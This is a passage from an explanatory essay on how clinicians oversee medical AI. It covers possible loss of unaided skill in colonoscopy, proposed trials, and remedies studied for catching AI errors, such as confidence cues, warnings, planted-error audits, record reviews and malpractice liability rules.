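Existing experiments in other fields might offer a first indication. In the lung pathology trial, half of the pathologists worked with AI first and then alone, so comparing their unaided accuracy with the other half's could reveal a short-term effect of using AI. Pathologists' memory of the cases could distort the comparison, and it couldn't show the effects of years of use.

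Budzyń and his co-authors point to aviation research linking heavy automation to weaker manual flying. That makes a similar effect in medicine plausible, but its size may differ because reading a scan is not like flying an aircraft by hand. In the heart-sound experiment, participants became less sure of their first answers, but those answers stayed about equally accurate, so a drop in confidence doesn't by itself show lost ability.

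### What a decline would do to oversight

Clinicians usually catch an AI's error by noticing something the AI missed or misread. If their own detection declines, they have less basis for questioning its output, even if they are no more inclined to defer to it.

Suppose an AI misses 100 growths. An endoscopist working alone would find 50 of them, but when working with the AI dismisses a fifth of those because it didn't mark them, and so catches 40. If the endoscopist's unaided detection then falls by a fifth, roughly the size of the Polish decline, they would find only 40 alone and catch 32 with the AI. Relative self-reliance is 80% both before the decline (40 of 50) and after it (32 of 40), so a hospital that measured only deference would not notice the change.

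The loss would matter most for growths that AI is poor at finding. In the veterans' study, AI did not improve detection of sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that blend into the bowel wall and can also become cancerous. The Polish study left these lesions out of its detection rate to match the research linking that rate to later cancers. Budzyń and his co-authors agree that any decline might be larger for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort. AI also can't mark a growth that never appears on the screen, so the endoscopist still has to expose the whole bowel wall.

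A decline would also distort comparisons of clinicians working with and without AI. In the second period of the Polish study, detection was 2.9 points higher with AI than without it, which looks like a benefit, though the difference could be due to chance. But detection with AI was still 3.1 points lower than it had been before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI if the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors doing the unaided examinations in each trial had also been using AI.

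Unaided skill would matter less if the AI were always available and rarely missed anything. Jason Dominitz compared the devices to cars' reversing cameras, which might make drivers worse at reversing without them but could still prevent accidents overall. The comparison is fair about patients' outcomes, but it doesn't address the problem of a hospital that counts on its doctors to notice when the AI fails.

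### A trial that could settle it

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI. A simple crossover would have a problem, because any lasting effect of AI would carry over into the unaided period. A better trial would also include doctors who had not yet used AI, and would randomly assign endoscopists to three groups:

- One group works without AI until the trial ends.
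- One group uses AI on most days, with the software off on days chosen at random.
- One group uses AI for six months and then loses access to it.

Every endoscopist would take a test without AI before the trial, at six months, and again several months later. Each test would use new recordings of equal difficulty in which the growths were already known. The researchers would also record detection and withdrawal times in routine examinations without AI. Staff would schedule patients before anyone knew which days had AI, so they could not steer patients toward or away from those days.

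If detection fell equally in all three groups, the cause would be a change in patients, season or workload. If the AI groups did worse on the recordings, and the doctors who had lost access to AI recovered slowly or not at all, they had probably lost skill. If the AI groups did worse only in routine examinations and spent less time inspecting the bowel, lower effort would be the more likely cause. Recordings test only whether a doctor recognises a growth on the screen, so independent reviewers would also need to rate how much of the bowel wall each doctor exposed in real examinations.

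The trial would have to be much larger than the Polish study. By a rough calculation, each group would need about 820 unaided examinations to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 28.4% and 22.4%, if the examinations were independent. Results from the same doctor are correlated, which could double that number, so each group might need more than 30 doctors doing 50 examinations each. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many examinations.

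A separate trial could randomly assign dozens of new trainees to learn with or without AI and then compare their unaided examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues did this with six doctors.

Finding doctors who have never used AI will become harder. After seeing the results of its study, the veterans' health system decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. It could switch the software off for a random 1% of these procedures, giving researchers about 2,400 unaided examinations a year. They could then track whether unaided detection continued to fall, but they could not measure what AI had already changed without a comparison group of doctors who had never used it.

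## What makes clinicians catch more of a system's errors?

The most promising remedy so far is a signal that shows clinicians which AI answers to doubt. It raised physicians' scores in a randomised trial where half of the AI's advice contained planted errors, though it may work less well on errors that AI models make on their own. Three other popular ideas have had disappointing results. Having clinicians commit to an answer before seeing the AI's did not help in Schlicker's heart-sound experiment, and explanations did not clearly protect them from the AI's errors in Jabbour's experiment. In Chanda's experiment, most physicians gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

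### Signals from other AI models

A physician who can't check every answer thoroughly needs to know where to spend the effort. Qazi and colleagues tested a way to show this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial they posted in June 2026. Their 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues:

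- ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, to set expectations
- an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on the average of three language models from different families

The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the researchers' first trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues may have offset about half of that loss. This comparison is rough, because the second trial used a newer model and had no group with error-free advice. The same physicians got both cues, so we can't tell which one helped.

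The traffic light depends on the other three models detecting the error. They had a good chance of doing so in this study because the researchers had inserted the errors into the recommendations. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison in which language models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors, so ChatGPT's own errors may be harder for the other models to detect. If all three make the same error, the light turns green beside a wrong diagnosis, and the physician has more reason to accept it than without the light.

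An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose physicians catch 40% of wrong recommendations without a light, 70% of those with a red light and 20% of those with a green one. If *r* is the share of wrong recommendations that get a red light, the catch rate is:

*r* × 70% + (1 − *r*) × 20%

Physicians catch 65% of the errors when the models mark 90% of them red, but 30% when the models mark only 20%, which is fewer than they catch without the light. The light helps only if it marks more than 40% of the errors red.

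Averaging can also hide useful disagreement. *AI Consilium* cites research in which pressure for consensus among AI models suppressed a correct minority view. Averaging can have a similar effect without any discussion, because ratings of 90%, 90% and 30% average to a fairly reassuring 70%. Showing the lowest rating would preserve the warning but cause more false alarms.

A more basic objection is that if other models can recognise an error, the software could withhold or correct the recommendation before any physician sees it. The remaining errors would mostly be ones those models had missed, so a traffic light from the same models would be least reliable on them.

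### Warnings about AI error

A warning is easier to add than a traffic light, and it might be enough to satisfy the EU's AI Act. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with students and online volunteers, but did not recruit clinicians.

Participants imagined that they were clinicians and sorted images of tissue as positive or negative, according to whether they showed more dark or light cells. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 images. It was right about 50 and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same mix of dark and light cells. Participants then sorted 25 more images without the AI.

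In the first experiment, 175 students received different information about the AI beforehand. The table gives their error rates on the type of image the AI misjudged.

| What students read about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |

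The two statements about accuracy mean the same thing. The one about errors seemed to protect students more, but the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. The clearest difference was between students who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong and students who read nothing. The warned students made fewer errors, though the difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the work with the AI. By then, the uninformed students were following the AI more often, while the warned students had stayed cautious.

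The uninformed students did notice that the AI made mistakes, and their estimate of its error rate, 22%, was closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate. Knowing roughly how often an AI is wrong evidently doesn't stop people from following it when it is wrong.

A general warning also reduced errors. In the second experiment, with 198 participants, those who read that AI systems "are not infallible" made errors on about 17% of the misjudged images, compared with about 30% for those who had not read it. In the third experiment, warned participants still made more errors on the misjudged images than a group that worked without AI, so the warning removed only part of the harm.

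These results are hard to apply to medicine. Anyone who looked carefully could see which colour was more common, whereas even a careful clinician may be unable to tell that a diagnosis is wrong. Participants also read the warning a few minutes before they needed it, but a radiologist who sees the same warning every morning for a year will probably stop noticing it.

The wording used to describe an AI's accuracy to clinicians still deserves care, because it is easy to change. Participants in Schlicker's study learned that their AI had been 96% accurate, and one of the cues in Qazi's study reported ChatGPT's accuracy. A hospital could instead tell staff the error rate, preferably for the kinds of patients on whom the AI errs most often.

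### AI before or after the physician

Asking the physician to answer first should preserve an independent opinion, and listing the disagreements with the AI afterwards should show where to look again. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) combined both ideas. The trial gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and its suggested next steps before answering. The other group answered first, using conventional resources, and then saw the AI's analysis.

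In both groups, the AI then produced a table showing which diagnoses came from the physician, the AI or both, with a short critique of each. Physicians could question the AI about the table before settling on an answer.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI after the physician | 82% |
| AI before the physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians clearly did better with either order than with conventional resources. The 3-point difference between the orders could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

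The trial doesn't show whether seeing the AI's answer first helps physicians catch its errors, because it included no planted errors and did not report a catch rate. The AI scored higher than the physicians, so any arrangement that led them to follow it more closely would have raised their average. The closest evidence on harm comes from the group that answered before seeing the AI's analysis. After they saw it, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, by one point in all but one of them.

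The table of disagreements may have contributed to the improvement. Goh's earlier trial used the same cases and scoring but found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. Everett and colleagues attribute the better result to the design of the collaboration. But no group used the same AI without the table, and no group reconsidered its answers without AI, so the table's effect is unknown.

A list of disagreements between the physician and the AI leaves out any error they share. In the trial behind the analysis that Amoei and colleagues cite, this problem was worse when the physician answered first, because the physician's answer then became part of the AI's input. The AI echoed physicians' diagnoses, and it also repeated all of their recommended next steps in 52% of the sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 24% when it answered first.

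Software could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, and showing its result only after the physician has answered. The two opinions would then be independent, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence that they are correct. Nobody has tested whether this arrangement helps physicians catch planted errors.

### AI that checks the clinician

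The AI can instead check the clinician's work and warn of a possible error after the clinician has examined the patient and made a decision. If the AI misses a problem, the clinician has at least decided without relying on it. The warnings in Germany's PRAIM screening study worked this way.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant based on GPT-4o in 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the assistant. It read the record as the officer filled it in and showed a green signal for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. Officers could ignore the signals.

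The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. But after adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

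Reviewers found that officers with the assistant more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. They also examined 1,000 cases with red alerts, and the results suggest why the assistant did not help more.

| Experts' review of 1,000 red alerts | Number |
|---|---|
| AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 42 |
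| Officer followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Officer followed it partly | 573 |
| Officer did not follow it | 232 |
| Officer's response clinically justified | 284 |

The main problem here was under-reliance. Officers left much of the good advice unused, and the experts considered 72% of their responses unjustified. The trial offered no incentive to follow the alerts. An earlier study of a nearly identical tool in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), reported fewer diagnostic and treatment errors, but only when an active campaign encouraged clinicians to use it.

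Alerts may also work better when they are rare and specific. PRAIM's warning appeared for fewer than one woman in 100 and marked the suspicious area, and radiologists changed their decision in 48% of cases. The Kenyan assistant commented on whole consultations, where responding to one alert could require several changes.

Reversing the roles doesn't remove the risk of false reassurance. A green signal on a dangerous case could persuade an officer to stop thinking about it, and the review of red alerts doesn't show how often that happened. The assistant also can't make up for a question the officer never asked.

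### Planting errors in routine work

The most direct way for a hospital to measure how well its clinicians catch AI errors is to plant errors in their normal workload, as in the audits that Evans and colleagues suggest. Planted errors might also keep clinicians alert, since they could no longer assume that nearly every output was right.

The main difficulty is the number of errors an audit needs. If clinicians catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the observed catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could be quite different. A standard 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is:

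(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

*p* is the observed catch rate, *n* is the number of planted errors, and *z* is 1.96. If clinicians catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 38% to 96% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |
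| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% |

Fifty planted errors are enough to tell a department that catches most errors from one that catches half, but too few to track gradual changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, a hospital would need about 80 planted errors before the fall and 80 after it. For a fall from 80% to 70%, it would need about 290 in each period. Five errors per doctor give almost no information about individual doctors, so a hospital shouldn't use the results to rank or discipline them.

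These figures assume that every planted error is an independent test. Some doctors are more careful than others and some errors are easier to see, so real audits would usually need more planted errors. Measuring separate catch rates for missed diseases and false alarms would raise the number further.

Planting many errors at once would produce results quickly but also make clinicians more watchful than usual. If only one scan in 200 contained a planted error, a department reading 250 scans a day would need 40 working days, or 10,000 scans, to collect 50 results.

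Planting errors works better with stored images than in urgent care. A radiology department can correct a planted error as soon as the radiologist signs the fictitious patient's report. An emergency department would need simulations, because it can't safely give a real patient a falsely low triage level or put a fictitious one in the waiting room.

### Checking records and watching for patterns

Hospitals can study the errors an AI makes in real use by comparing its output with the record the clinician signed. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) is a rare example, from the Kenyan clinics. Physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024, when officers pressed a button to request advice from an earlier version of the assistant.

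The reviewers judged that 115 of the AI's responses contained potentially harmful advice, most often an unsuitable drug. Officers adopted this advice fully in 25 cases, partly in 42 and not at all in 48, a catch rate of 42% (95% confidence interval 33% to 51%). Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients. In the same consultations, the AI's advice removed or reduced a risk in the officer's original note in 118 cases, while such a risk remained in 548.

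Such reviews take physicians' time, and the 1,469 records were only 1.9% of the clinics' consultations over three months. The method also requires saving the AI's output, because the final note alone doesn't show whether a wrong drug came from the officer or the AI.

Some errors show up only across thousands of patients. If an accurate score gives 2,000 patients a 5% risk of sepsis, about 100 of them should develop it, and the number would exceed 120 by chance only about 2% of the time. A hospital that counted 200 cases could be sure that the score was wrong. This kind of monitoring could have exposed the cost-based score's bias against Black patients if someone had compared the score with illness rather than cost.

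Monitoring can't help patients the AI has already misdescribed. It can also make patients seem low-risk when they did well because of good care, as with the asthma patients in the pneumonia data.

### Practice without AI

Regular work without AI could preserve the skill that clinicians need to recognise its errors. It would also give the hospital a current measure of how well they perform unaided. But the Polish colonoscopy study suggests that this may not be enough. Its endoscopists did 47% of their later examinations without AI, and detection fell in those examinations. If AI caused the fall, frequent practice without AI did not prevent it.

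Practice on recorded cases with feedback might help more. Endoscopists don't find out in ordinary work which growths they missed, but a practice session could show them immediately. Using recorded cases also avoids withholding useful AI from real patients. No trial covered here has tested whether such sessions keep clinicians' detection from declining or help them catch more of the AI's errors.

### What mock jurors punish

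The remedies above assume that clinicians want to check but find it difficult. Another approach is to hold them liable for failing to check, as malpractice law already does to some extent. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, describes research by Michael Bernstein and colleagues on how AI affects jurors' judgements. The researchers used invented cases because most real malpractice cases settle out of court or take years.

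In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed (652 participants) or a lung cancer (682 participants). The researchers varied what an AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
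|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it, but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were harshest on radiologists who had dismissed a correct AI flag. Telling jurors about the AI's errors made them less harsh, by 24 points in the brain-bleed case but only about 6 in the lung-cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggested that people tend to think of AI as "magic" until they hear how often it is wrong.

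When the AI had also missed the abnormality, jurors were no harsher on the radiologist than when no AI was involved, and much less harsh than when the radiologist had dismissed a correct flag. In such misses, the AI makes a dangerous case look safe and the reviewer accepts it. A radiologist who wanted only to avoid losing a lawsuit would therefore follow up every flag, including false alarms, but would have no extra reason to search the scans that the AI left unmarked. Bernstein told Axios that he worries about more "defensive medicine", meaning needless scans and examinations.

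The order of work also affected jurors. In a second study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people read about a radiologist who had dismissed an AI's correct flag for a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The study can't show whether jurors cared about the second reading or about the radiologist having formed an opinion without AI.

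Reading twice may protect the radiologist more than the patient. It changed the jurors' opinion of the radiologist, who reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions of the story. Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC (2026) that reading twice also takes longer. A hospital that adopted the practice for legal reasons would still need to measure whether its radiologists caught more errors.

These experiments are a limited guide to real trials because participants answered a single question after reading a short account, with no lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion among jurors. They also measured jurors' reactions, not doctors' behaviour, so the effect on doctors' checking is an inference.

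### Would a liability shield help?

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US physicians, called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The developer would be responsible instead, along with any hospital or insurer that had required doctors to use the product. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance.

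The AMA argues that physicians can't always do the checking the law expects. An AI might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to verify what data it used, even under the threat of a lawsuit.

Developers can currently use contracts to leave responsibility with the doctor. Bettelheim describes an Alabama case about a patient's death after heart screening, where the software's developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The AMA's framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). These clauses can require one party to cover another's legal costs.

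*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises a commentary by Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who argue for keeping doctors responsible because clinicians weigh options differently when they must answer for the result. They add that this responsibility is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision. Their argument is most convincing for treatment choices, where the doctor has to fit general advice to a particular patient, and weaker for a radiologist with seconds to spend on a scan the AI has not marked.

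A liability shield could also increase deference to the AI, depending on how legislators write it. If it protected doctors who followed wrong AI advice but not those who wrongly overruled good advice, agreeing with the AI would become the legally safe choice in almost every case. A shield that required a documented independent assessment would give doctors a reason to check the advice, although some might document an assessment they never made.

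Making developers pay for more of the harm could reduce the number of errors that reach clinicians. The disclosure rules could also help in court, because jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally support making developers responsible for monitoring their products. AdvaMed, the device makers' association, opposes extra monitoring that doesn't reflect a product's risk.

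Researchers could test directly whether liability improves checking. They could give groups of clinicians the same planted AI errors, tell each group that a different liability rule applied, and compare how many missed diseases and false alarms each group caught. If clinicians under greater liability accepted more false alarms without catching more missed diseases, that would suggest liability had made them defer to the AI more, not check it better.
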